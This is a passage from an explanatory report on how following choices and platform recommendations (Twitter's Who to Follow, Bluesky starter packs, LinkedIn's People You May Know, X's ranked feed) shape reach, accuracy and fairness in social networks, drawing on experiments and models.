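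The studies also differ in what users need from the network. Users in the simulation read only three items at a time, and agreement among similar people helps them choose which three, just as someone choosing a film might well want to know that three friends liked it. In the Twitter study, the set of items is already fixed and the user only needs to receive each one once, as with news of a train strike.

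Real users are more likely to follow accounts whose posts they have seen several times. They may treat the repeats as a recommendation, or they may have missed the earlier posts. The second explanation is plausible for people with crowded feeds. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that users who received more tweets an hour needed more exposures before they adopted a new hashtag or convention. A second copy may therefore be useful even to someone who wants each item only once, although it also adds to the crowding.

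Repeated posts of a link can also carry different opinions. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat two posts of the same link as identical, even if one praises the article and the other points out an error in it. A user who switched to the efficient set might still see the article but miss the correction.

How much a second copy adds also depends on where it came from. If three of Alice's followees read an article separately and each shared it, she learns that it convinced three people. If two of them reposted it from the third, she may have learned only one person's opinion. Such reposting is more likely when her followees follow one another, so the clustering that brings Alice more copies also makes each copy weaker evidence.

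## Human groups that choose whom to learn from

A network can spread information quickly and still leave its members wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied accuracy, the last measure of efficiency, by letting people choose their sources and checking whether their beliefs move closer to the truth. In the experiments so far, choosing has helped most when people could see who had been right before.

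### Guessing correlations in groups of twelve

*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments with 1,421 participants in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, participants guessed the correlation in a scatter plot, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a straight line). Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some plots were harder to read because they had few points, outliers or a curved pattern. Nobody knew who had the clear plots. More accurate participants earned more money.

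Participants first guessed alone. Those in a network then saw the guesses of the people they followed and could revise their own. In the first experiment, some people worked alone, some followed three people the researchers picked at random, and some could choose after each round up to three people to follow. All received feedback on performance. In the second experiment, everyone in a network could choose whom to follow, but people in some groups saw no scores, in others only their own score, and in others everyone's scores.

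In the first experiment, some people chose their sources without a recommender proposing links. Their errors were 17% smaller than those of people in fixed networks, and the error of their group's average guess was 18% smaller. These advantages grew to 36% and 40% in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, when people had had time to find good sources.

### How much came from rewiring and how much from feedback

*The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the estimated difference between each condition and the next. Groups that could choose freely and see everyone's scores did equally well in both experiments, so the table uses them as the reference point. It adds up the differences to show how much larger the average individual error was in every other condition than in these groups. The sums are approximate because they combine separate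 estimates.

| Condition | Extra error, all rounds | Extra error, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sources, everyone's scores | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen sources, own score only | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Fixed sources, with feedback | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| Chosen sources, no scores | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Alone, with feedback | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Alone, no feedback | 0.094 | 0.120 |

In the first experiment, seeing three random people's guesses reduced the error by 0.056 compared with working alone. Being able to choose those people reduced it by another 0.038, so rewiring accounts for about 40% of the total gain.

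But rewiring achieved this only when people saw scores. People who could choose their sources but saw no scores did slightly worse than people who had feedback but no choice. Feedback probably didn't help mainly by teaching people to read scatter plots, because it hardly helped those who worked alone, and first guesses, made before anyone saw other people's answers, were about equally good in all conditions. The experiments can't show exactly how much of the gain came from rewiring and how much from feedback, because no group had a fixed network without feedback.

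When participants could see everyone's scores, the correlation between a participant's score and number of followers was 0.62. It was 0.3 when they saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw none. Having a large audience, one of the two meanings of reach, was therefore a good sign of accuracy only when followers could see other people's scores.

Copying the best member can't explain the whole improvement. The average guess of a group that chose its sources had a 16% lower error than the guesses of the best person among those working alone with feedback. In the first experiment's networks, even the people whose first guesses were best overall improved by about 7%, because they weren't the best in every round.

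Good guessers have to know when to listen to benefit from this. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how far people stuck to their first guess. Someone who first guesses 0.8, sees an average of 0.6 among the people they follow and settles on 0.75 has kept three-quarters of the original difference, which gives a value of 0.75. People generally stuck more closely to their first guess when it was accurate. This may also explain why popularity tracked performance slightly even without scores, since a person who feels sure of an answer can stop following those who disagree with it.

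### When the best-informed members changed

After round 10, the researchers reshuffled the quality of the plots without telling anyone. A participant who had attracted followers because their plots were clear might now see a few scattered points.

By then, the networks had become quite centralised, scoring about 0.58 on a scale from 0 (everyone has equally many followers) to 1 (everyone follows a single person). If all 12 members used all three of their links, this score would mean that the most popular member had about eight followers. In the rounds just after the reshuffle, the score fell by 0.046, equivalent to that member losing roughly half a follower. Popular members kept most of their followers at first, while some people tried other sources. The networks then reorganised around the newly well-informed members.

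Groups that could choose their sources and got some feedback reduced their errors over time, both before and after the reshuffle. Groups in fixed networks showed no such trend. Individuals who could choose their sources but saw no scores may have got worse after the reshuffle, though the evidence is weak.

In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, networks that responded quickly to changes in performance did well when conditions changed often, while slower ones eventually made smaller errors when changes were rare. Adding noise to the performance scores reduced the networks' advantage over a crowd of independent guessers until it disappeared. *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks*, another simulation study, found that the more strictly agents dropped poor performers, the worse the group did in the long run.

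Social media users rarely get scores like these. They see likes and reposts, which measure approval, and may never learn the correct answer. They may also be slower to drop a source that has got worse, since the Twitter users Myers and Leskovec tracked added far more links than they removed.

### Learning to ignore false reassurance

*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022) found that a network can mislead people at first and help them later. The experiment put 2,786 participants in groups of about 15. Each person began a round with $1 and could pay 50 cents to "evacuate" before a possible disaster. One person in each group knew whether the disaster would happen. In the network conditions, people could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their followers, and they earned 5 cents for every other player who acted correctly, unless the disaster caught them.

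In the first round, people in networks spread far more false reassurance than true warnings. When a disaster was coming, only about 20% evacuated, no more than among people who couldn't communicate. After each round, people in some groups could change whom they followed, based on how others had just performed. By the fourth round, 77% of people in these groups made the right decision, compared with 67% in fixed networks and 59% without communication.

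To test whether the shape of the network was enough to produce the improvement, Shirado put new players into exact copies of networks that earlier groups had built. Shirado concludes that the improvement depends on the combination of people's experience and the changes in their links. A good network may therefore be much less useful to different people, because its links reflect what its original members learned about one another.

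### When one account has too much influence

Centralisation helped in the correlation game, but Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain how it can make a large group wrong. Everyone in their model starts with an independent, noisy guess that is right on average. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they listen to, which may include their own. If everyone can hear everyone else, directly or through others, beliefs normally settle on a single value:

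final belief = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is person i's first guess and sᵢ is that person's influence, with all influences adding up to 1. Golub and Jackson prove that the final belief approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, their initial error never averages out.

The earlier ring and hub of ten accounts illustrate this. Suppose everyone gives half the weight to their own belief and splits the other half equally among the accounts they follow. The true value is 50, the hub first guesses 70, and the nine spokes' guesses average 50. Each spoke moves halfway towards 70, which brings their average to 60. The hub moves halfway towards the spokes' average, which also brings it to 60, and everyone eventually settles there. With 999 spokes, the group would still settle at 60, because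 the hub's influence is one-half whatever the size of the group.

In the ring, each person has one-tenth of the influence, so the same ten guesses lead to 52. With 1,000 members, the result would be 50.02. If all first guesses are equally reliable, the expected squared error is 10% of a single guess's in the ten-person ring and 28% in the hub, but news arrives much sooner in the hub.

Golub and Jackson show that the speed at which a group agrees is generally unrelated to its accuracy. A large group agrees at once whether its members all copy one person or listen equally to everyone, but it gets close to the truth only in the second case.

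Ignoring the hub most of the time doesn't by itself solve the problem. If each spoke gives the hub only 1% of its weight, and the hub gives all the spokes together only 1%, the hub's influence is still one-half, although agreement takes much longer. An account's influence depends on the balance between the attention it receives and the attention it gives to others. If each spoke gives the hub 10% and the hub gives the spokes 90% in total, the hub's influence falls to one-tenth.

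Follower counts can also fail to reflect influence at all. Suppose ten people stand in a line, and each gives 90% of their weight to the opinion of the person ahead and 10% to that of the person behind. The first person gives the 90% to their own opinion, and the last does the same with the 10%. Only one other person listens to the first person directly, but the first person has about 89% of the total influence.

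The theorem doesn't contradict the results of the correlation game. People in the model never change whom they trust, and no one is far better informed than the rest. In the game, some people had much clearer plots, and followers could find out who they were. Golub and Jackson warn against paying too much attention to a few pundits, but they make an exception for pundits whose information dominates everyone else's.

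Experiments with human groups give mixed results on centralisation. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes an experiment in which decentralised groups became more accurate over time, while centralised ones were more likely to increase their error. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first guesses are distributed as well as on the network. For example, if everyone in the ring tends to guess 20% too low, averaging leaves the group 20% too low. Adding a hub without that bias would halve the error.

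### Fast networks and hard problems

Guessing a number is different from searching for a good solution, such as a design or a treatment. Lazer and Friedman simulated agents searching a landscape of solutions with many peaks, where height represents quality. The agents improved their own solutions in small steps or copied a better-performing contact. Networks that spread solutions faster led to worse results in the long run.

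Suppose the landscape has one peak of height 60 and another of height 100. In a fully connected group, everyone copies the first person to climb the lower peak, and nobody finds the higher one. If the same people stand in a line, news of the lower peak spreads slowly enough for someone at the far end to climb the higher one. Their solution then spreads back along the line.

Later studies disagree about when this happens:

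- *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, an experiment built around a data science competition, found that groups with slow networks discovered significantly better solutions in every trial.
- An experiment by Mason and Watts found that fast networks were clearly better.
- Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that slow networks win if people copy their best-performing contact, while fast networks win if people copy the most common solution among their contacts.
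- Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that clustering in 16-person networks led people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories.

*Copy or collaborate* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) suggests that the conflict comes partly from what people do with their links. In its simulation, agents with different skills notice different possible next steps. An agent can copy a contact's solution, or collaborate by asking its contacts what they would try next in its position. When 16 agents only copied, a line did better than a fully connected network, but the fully connected network did better when agents only collaborated.

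On hard problems, groups that mostly copied found a worse best solution than the same agents would have found alone, but their average member did better because good solutions spread. A group could do well on both measures by collaborating first and copying later.

Reposting is closer to copying than to collaboration. An account with a huge audience can quickly spread a good solution to people who need one now, but it may also stop them from looking for a better one. Losing that search matters more for a research community than for travellers who want to know which trains are running.

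### Behaviours that need several exposures

People often adopt a risky or demanding behaviour, such as joining a protest, only after several of their contacts have done so. Sociologists have argued that such behaviours spread better in clustered networks, where several contacts are likely to reach the same person. By contrast, clustering limited how many people an item reached in the news-sharing simulation by Cimini and colleagues.

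*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) compares clustered and random networks using two adoption probabilities. Until a person has met a set number of different adopters, each exposure leads to adoption with probability p₁. From that number on, the probability is p₂, which is higher than p₁ if the behaviour benefits from reinforcement.

Suppose the required number is two, and two early adopters have four followers each. In a clustered network they share four followers, each of whom adopts with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In a random network they have eight different followers, each of whom adopts with probability p₁.

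| p₁ | p₂ | Expected new adopters, shared followers | Expected new adopters, separate followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Reinforcement raises the chance of adoption in both rows, but sharing followers helps only in the first. In the second, a single exposure leads to adoption so often that reaching more people is better.

Across Wan and colleagues' full simulations, random networks usually spread behaviours at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks were ahead by 5% or more in only 22% of the probability combinations tested. Their advantage shrank when people had more contacts or stayed influential for longer. With p₁ at 0.1, for instance, ten exposures to the same adopter lead to adoption 65% of the time, so a second adopter is less necessary.

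A very popular account can give millions of people a first exposure, which may be enough for a news item to spread. It would do little to spread a behaviour with p₁ close to zero unless its followers also saw other people adopt it. Reinforcement can spread a useless treatment as easily as a useful one, so a widely adopted behaviour isn't necessarily a wise one.

### When to follow a popular account

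Whether a popular account improves a group's beliefs depends on how much better informed it is than its followers. In the ten-account example, if all first guesses are independent and unbiased, the hub network is more accurate than the ring only if the hub's typical error is less than about half of everyone else's. With 1,000 accounts and the same influence for the hub, its typical error would have to be less than about an eighteenth of everyone else's, because the ring averages many more independent guesses. The hub's advantage can be smaller if the other accounts share a bias that it doesn't have.

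This bar doesn't apply to a single follower. Averaging one's own guess with that of any equally reliable, independent person halves the expected squared error, however many followers that person has. The harm arises when many people choose the same source, and none of them has a reason to take that harm into account.

A popular account is probably worth following if people followed it because they could see it was accurate, and would leave if it stopped being accurate. The participants who saw everyone's scores were in roughly this situation. If an account became popular because it was easy to find or because it posts what people like to hear, its popularity is little reason to expect accuracy.

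Even with reliable scores, following only the top performer is a mistake. Almaatouq and colleagues averaged the guesses of a group's best members and found that dropping the weakest made the average more accurate and less variable, until about four members were left. The best member's guess alone was less accurate and more variable than the average of those four.

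## Account suggestions at Twitter and LinkedIn

Users of a large service rarely see scores like those in the correlation game and can't look through millions of accounts, so most services suggest a few. Users still decide whether to accept, but software determines which accounts they consider. Researchers have measured how these suggestions changed audiences on Twitter and job moves on LinkedIn.

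### How "Who to Follow" picked accounts

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in July 2010. Gupta and colleagues, who worked on it, describe an algorithm that began by finding a user's "circle of trust". To find Alice's circle, a simulated walker starts at her account, moves to a random account she follows, then to one which that account follows, and so on, returning to Alice from time to time. The 500 or so accounts it visits most often form her circle.

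The algorithm then ranked the accounts that the circle follows, using SALSA, a method from web search. A second walk goes from a circle member to an account that member follows, then back to a circle member who follows the same account. Suppose Alice's circle is Bob, Cora and Dev. Bob follows Fay and Gus, Cora follows Fay, Gus and Hana, and Dev follows only Fay. Over many steps, the walk visits each account they follow in proportion to the number of circle members who follow it. Fay therefore scores 3/6, Gus 2/6 and Hana 1/6, so Fay appears first in Alice's suggestions.

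The standard version of the service blended about 20 algorithms. One counted how many of Alice's followees follow a candidate account. Another suggested Ian to Alice if she follows Bob, Bob follows Ian and Ian follows her. The service therefore drew on Alice's followers as well as her followees' followees, as the best local rule in the news-sharing simulation did.

By 2013, Twitter was building a replacement that would use these methods only to produce candidates, which a learned recommender would then rescore. The recommender could draw on retweets, replies and profile details, including follower counts, so it could account for popularity directly.

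Twitter compared algorithms by their follow-through rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted. Gupta and colleagues warn that this rate doesn't measure the quality of the new links, and that new users accept suggestions more readily than experienced ones. They therefore also tracked how much users later engaged with the accounts they had accepted. Both measures describe how users respond to suggestions, but they don't show how much of a new account's material a user was already getting, or what happens to accounts that Twitter rarely suggests.

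### Why a two-step walk favours large audiences

None of the original walks looked at follower counts, yet a short calculation shows why they would favour popular accounts. Suppose a network has E follow links, and account j has kⱼ followers. A walker goes from Alice to a random followee, and from there to a random followee of that account. If links are random apart from how many followers and followees each account has, the link used in the second step is equally likely to be any of the E links. Since kⱼ of them end at j,

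P(walker ends at j) ≈ kⱼ/E

In a network with a million links, the walker ends at an account with 10,000 followers 1% of the time, and at one with 100 followers 0.01% of the time. The popular account comes up 100 times as often because 100 times as many links lead to it. Eva, who has no followers, never comes up. The walk favours accounts with large audiences and ignores access.

Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, prove an exact version of this formula, with a correction that is tiny in large networks. They also checked it against a week of Twitter's suggestions from October 2015. The number of suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between accounts with a handful of followers and those with more than ten million. It was lowest for the most popular accounts, probably because Twitter had adjusted the algorithm to suggest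 them less often.

The same arithmetic explains why the accounts people follow tend to have more followers than the average account. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) gives the expected number of contacts of the account at the end of a random link as Σk²/Σk, where k is each account's number of contacts. This is higher than the plain average unless every account has the same number. In the earlier example of a hub with nine spokes, the average account has 1.8 followers, but the account at the end of a random link has 5 on average.

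The hub is also a case where the two-step formula fails. A two-step walk from any spoke goes to the hub and then to a spoke, so it never suggests the hub to a spoke. The links here are far from random, and every spoke already follows the hub.

### How unfollowing limits popularity

If users only ever added links, suggestions of this kind would keep enlarging the biggest audiences. But an account with many followers also has many people who might drop it. Colman and Rodgers (2018), in *Local rewiring rules for evolving complex networks*, study this balance in a network where each of N accounts always follows m others. At each step, a random account replaces one of its followees. With probability p the replacement is a followee of a followee, and with probability q it is a random account. If nobody joins the network, p and q add up to 1, and an account with k followers has these chances of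 gaining or losing one:

gain = pk/(mN) + q/N

loss = k/(mN)

The difference is (q/N)(1 − k/m). An account's follower count therefore tends to move toward the average, m. The table gives the chances for 1,000 accounts that each follow ten others, when 90% of replacements are local.

| Followers | Chance of gaining one | Chance of losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019% | 0.010% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
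| 100 | 0.91% | 1.00% |

An account with 100 followers gains new ones almost 50 times as often as an account with one follower, but it loses followers faster than it gains them, so very popular accounts are rare. Colman and Rodgers give an exact solution for a case in which new accounts also join. When each account follows ten others, five-sixths of the steps in this case are local replacements, and only about one account in 14,000 has 100 or more followers.

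When random replacements are very rare, small groups of accounts that follow only each other can gain far more followers than the formula predicts. If two popular accounts follow only each other, for example, a user who replaces one with an account it follows ends up following the other, so the pair keeps the follower. Such groups remain dominant until a member replaces a link inside the group, and then their audience shrinks quickly.

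This limiting effect is probably weaker on real services. The model assumes that users unfollow an account every time they follow a new one, but the Twitter users whom Myers and Leskovec tracked mostly added links.

### What changed when Twitter began making suggestions

Su and colleagues measured the effect of "Who to Follow" by comparing the four weeks before its launch with the four weeks after it had reached everyone. Counting clicks on suggestions would have been misleading, because some people who clicked would have followed the account anyway, while others may have noticed a suggestion and followed the account later by another route. The number of new links per day rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million, an increase of about 22%. Twitter released no other major product at that time, and the increase remained after adjusting for the day of the week and the growing number of users.

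Su and colleagues then grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster than before, while accounts with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

This gap arises because the largest accounts were already growing more slowly than smaller ones. The two-step formula gives every account the same number of suggestions per follower, but the same added growth is a larger relative increase for a slow-growing account. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, while those with 100 to 1,000 grew by about 0.3%. Suppose suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to every account's daily growth. The largest accounts then grow by 0.15% a day, which is 50% faster than before, while the smaller ones grow by 0.35%, which is 17% faster.

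In the 2015 data, users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. They may have recognised the names, or the suggestions may have been better because Twitter had more data on those accounts. Su and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap in 2010 came from this difference in acceptance, because Twitter no longer had records of its suggestions from that year.

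After the launch, the largest accounts still grew more slowly in percentage terms than mid-sized ones, although Su and colleagues call the result "rich get richer". Suggestions made smaller accounts catch up more slowly. They also shifted some new links to larger accounts, and the share going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%.

A post's potential spread grows more slowly than the account's audience. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million different followers of followers, or 1,000 per follower, while an account with a million followers had about ten million, or ten per follower. The followers of popular accounts have much more overlap among their own followers, so a repost by each additional follower can reach fewer new people.

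The launch also made the network more tightly clustered. The share of new links that closed a triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the median number of triangles that a new link closed rose from five to seven. Babaei and colleagues found that efficient followees rarely follow one another, so the extra links probably brought users more repeated information. Su and colleagues did not measure what information people received, so their data don't show whether the extra links were worth the attention they took.

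It also covers only a short period. Some of the links might have formed a few months later without any suggestion, and the data omit links that users had deleted by August 2011. The length of the period matters because the effects of suggestions can change over time. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), suggesting friends of friends could make people's numbers of connections more equal at first, but much less equal over a longer time. Part of the effect persisted after the suggestions stopped, because the links they had created influenced which links later formed naturally.

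### When users make the suggestions

Su and colleagues point out that without an algorithm, people might rely on lists of recommended accounts that are the same for everyone, which could favour popular accounts even more. Bluesky's starter packs, introduced in June 2024, offer a partial test. They are lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can compile and others can follow with one click.

Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, analysed all 335,416 packs that users created that year. The packs produced about 309 million follow links, a fifth of all those on the service, and up to 43% of a day's new follows. Only 6% of users appeared in a pack. In the four weeks after being added to one, they gained 85% more followers than similar users who weren't in any. Balduf and colleagues matched users on follower count, activity, account age and other traits, but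 creators may also have chosen members for qualities that the data don't capture.

Accounts that ended up in many packs were already more popular before packs existed, and their lead then widened. But the packs hardly changed who could receive information from whom. Without the links they created, the largest group of accounts that can all reach one another through follow links would shrink only from 16.61 million to 16.58 million. Most of the new links therefore gave people shorter or additional routes to accounts they could already reach.

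Unfollowing reversed little of these gains in the short term, since 94% of the links from packs still existed at the end of 2024. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) found that follower counts became much more unequal during the surge of new users after the US election that November. Packs were heavily used at the time, but so many people joined that other causes are possible. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) describes packs as recommendation without an algorithm, so accounts that are already popular evidently keep their advantage even without one.

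### Suggestions and minorities

The two-step walk can also put a minority at a disadvantage when people mostly follow others like themselves. Suppose 70% of users belong to a majority and 30% to a minority, and everyone follows the same number of accounts. Majority users give 10% of their links to minority accounts, and minority users give 50%. Minority accounts then receive 22% of all links (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%). A two-step walk ends at a minority account only 18.8% of the time (0.78 × 10% + 0.22 × 50%), because 78% of walks pass through a majority account on the way. If users accepted suggestions of both groups equally often, the minority's share of followers would fall below 22%.

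*Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) found the same dependence on the majority's habits in simulated networks. The study tested Twitter's algorithm and PageRank, a random-walk method for ranking accounts or web pages. Minorities were underrepresented among the top-ranked accounts when the majority preferred to follow its own members, proportionally represented when it had no preference, and overrepresented when it preferred to follow the minority. In some cases, minority users could improve their rank by following more accounts.

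*Link recommendations* (2022) tested five algorithms in simulated networks with a 30% minority, with each algorithm making 30 suggestions per user. Three of them (Twitter's algorithm, a version of PageRank centred on the user, and a simple two-step rule) mostly left the minority's visibility unchanged and otherwise tended to reduce it. Collaborative filtering, which suggests accounts followed by people with similar choices, sometimes raised or lowered it drastically. The thesis that includes this study, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), argues that such inequality comes from the interaction between an algorithm's goal and the existing network. The same algorithm may therefore cause harm on some services but not others.

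Limiting a popularity-based system to a user's own part of the network may do little to reduce the advantage of popular items on a large service. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) simulated feeds that rank posts and found that popular posts generally gained less of an advantage when the ranking covered only followed accounts, but the difference narrowed in larger systems. When users follow many accounts, what is popular among those accounts resembles what is popular everywhere.

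### LinkedIn's experiments with weak ties

The studies of Twitter and Bluesky measure who gained an audience. Experiments at LinkedIn measured whether suggestions helped the people who received them. Connections on LinkedIn need both people's consent, as in Jackson and Wolinsky's game, so access and audience are much the same.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding a job, because close friends tend to know the same things. This was hard to test because people looking for work add more contacts, and people with many contacts in common often work in the same field and may end up at the same company anyway.

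LinkedIn had randomly assigned members to different versions of "People You May Know", its algorithm for suggesting contacts, to test them. Some versions led people to form more ties with distant acquaintances, others more ties with people they shared many contacts with. Karthik Rajkumar, then at LinkedIn, and colleagues used these differences to estimate how each kind of tie affects job moves. Because the assignment was random, a difference in job moves between the groups was unlikely to come from differences in ambition or ability.

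The experiments covered more than 20 million people. The first set, in 2015, created over 19 million connections. The second, in 2019, created about two billion, and during it members submitted 70 million job applications and took 600,000 new jobs.

Rajkumar and colleagues measured the strength of a tie by how many contacts two people share:

strength = M/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

M is the number of mutual contacts, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the two people's total numbers of contacts. If one person has 150 contacts, the other has 200 and they share 10, the strength is 10/338, or about 0.03. A second measure counted the messages the two exchanged after connecting.

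They counted a job move as made through a tie when someone joined a company where a contact had already worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year. This doesn't prove that the contact helped. But if such moves had nothing to do with the tie, randomly causing people to form more ties of one kind shouldn't have changed the number of moves.

The experiments showed that weaker ties were more useful, although simple correlations had suggested the opposite. Wang and Uzzi (2022), in a commentary on the study, report that a tie with one mutual contact was more likely to lead to a job move than a tie with 25 or more. The chance nearly doubled between one and ten mutual contacts, then fell. The estimated chance for any single tie was below half a percent. When Rajkumar and colleagues measured strength by messages instead of mutual contacts, the ties with the fewest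 messages were the most useful.

Wang and Uzzi suggest that people who share some contacts are more willing to help each other, but still distant enough to have news the other hasn't heard. That willingness is a reason not to choose complete strangers, but it doesn't matter when the only aim is to receive posts.

The best kind of tie also depended on the industry. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that use more software, or whose work suits AI or can be done remotely, while strong ties led to more in industries that rely less on software. These comparisons use applications because the 2019 experiments were too recent for the researchers to track job moves by industry.

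### Why the LinkedIn result matters

Evidence of this kind is rare because a researcher has to control the suggestions, assign users at random and record what happens to them later. Shirado and Almaatouq and colleagues could randomise in small groups playing games, while Su and colleagues had data on a whole service but no randomisation. LinkedIn had both randomisation and data on a whole service, and a new job matters more to its users than an accepted suggestion.

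How a company sets its suggestion algorithm can therefore improve or worsen people's job prospects. The number of mutual contacts was one of the most important inputs to LinkedIn's algorithm. A version designed only to maximise accepted invitations would probably favour people with many mutual contacts. Beyond about ten mutual contacts, a tie becomes less useful for finding work, so the acceptance rate could be high even as users' job prospects worsened.

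The experiments don't show that weaker ties make the whole network more efficient. If one member hears of a job first and gets it, another applicant may miss out, and the study doesn't measure that loss. The study also had no demographic data, so it couldn't compare men and women or different ethnic groups. Wang and Uzzi cite a study of graduate placement in which the advantage of weak ties appeared to hold only for men.

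Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations*, use a theoretical model to study who gains when opportunities are limited. Suppose everyone needs one job lead. Each person hears about either two leads or none, and the chance of hearing about two is 50% in a privileged group and 10% in a less privileged group. Anyone with two leads passes one to a contact. The table gives each person's chance of getting a lead when the groups are the same size and nobody has more than one contact.

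| Who connects | Privileged | Less privileged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Privileged people with each other | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| Everyone within their own group | 75% | 19% | 47% |
| Everyone across the two groups | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Suppose a connection is worth the effort only if it raises this chance by more than 12 points. Without suggestions from the platform, privileged people then connect only with each other, because they gain 25 points from one another but would gain only 5 from someone in the other group, and nobody else connects. The gap between the groups widens even though nobody prefers their own group. Connections between the groups give the highest average chance because spare leads more often go to people who have none, but privileged people would do better with each other.

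In the model, a suggestion removes the effort of connecting, so people accept it. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the initial gap between the groups is large enough, suggesting connections across groups narrows that gap and raises total welfare. The argument depends on each lead going to only one person, as a referral does. A post on Twitter can go to every follower, so one person receiving it doesn't leave less for others.

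## X's ranked feed and the accounts people follow

X's default "For You" feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow and can leave out posts from accounts they do follow. A learned recommender picks and orders the posts by predicting how the user will react to each one. By contrast, when LinkedIn or Twitter suggests an account to follow, the suggestion alone doesn't add that account's posts to the user's feed.

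### How X ranks posts

Twitter published part of its feed code in 2023 but, according to Social Media Today, withheld various elements. X released a newer version on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and a much fuller one on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes the public code as 10 to 15 times larger after the August release, which included the weight that X gives each predicted reaction. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, explains how the system builds a new feed each time a user requests one:

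1. It gathers candidates. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search the rest of X. Phoenix cuts millions of posts down to a small set.
2. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, estimates the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, follow its author, report it, and so on.
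4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It adjusts the order. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, further posts by the same author lose part of theirs, and a final step moves similar posts apart.

These are some of the weights in the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share the post by copying its link | 20 |
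| Reply, quote, or send in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Soon after the release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights apply to the probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not to counts of likes and reports. On average, a user is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. Even if a report were only a thousand times less likely, the risk of one would cancel a little under half of what the chance of a like adds to the score.

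The formula can favour a stranger's post. Suppose Alice might see a post by Bob, whom she follows, or one by Hugo, whom she doesn't. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Bob's post | Hugo's post |
|---|---|---|
| Alice likes it | 10% | 4% |
| Alice replies | 1% | 4% |
| Alice follows the author | already does | 0.5% |
| Alice presses "Not interested" | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Weighted sum | 0.096 | 0.197 |
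| Score after the 75% rule | 0.096 | 0.148 |

Hugo's post ranks higher, although Alice is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to dismiss it. Most of its score comes from the chance that she will reply, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

If Alice followed Hugo, the 75% rule would no longer apply, and his post would score a third higher with the same probabilities. Thunder would also put his recent posts among the candidates. A follow on X is thus an input to the ranking, whereas in the link-choice models all information arrives through follows. The ranking also affects future follows. A predicted follow has eight times the weight of a predicted like, so the feed favours posts likely to win their authors new followers.

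The details may already have changed. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that Musk, X's owner, had announced two more changes to the recommendations. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live service uses exactly the published code and settings.

### Seven weeks with and without ranking

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked feed and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). At the time, X used an earlier version of the ranking than the one described above. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the formula Twitter published in spring 2023 also relied on predicted reactions and gave negative feedback a high weight.

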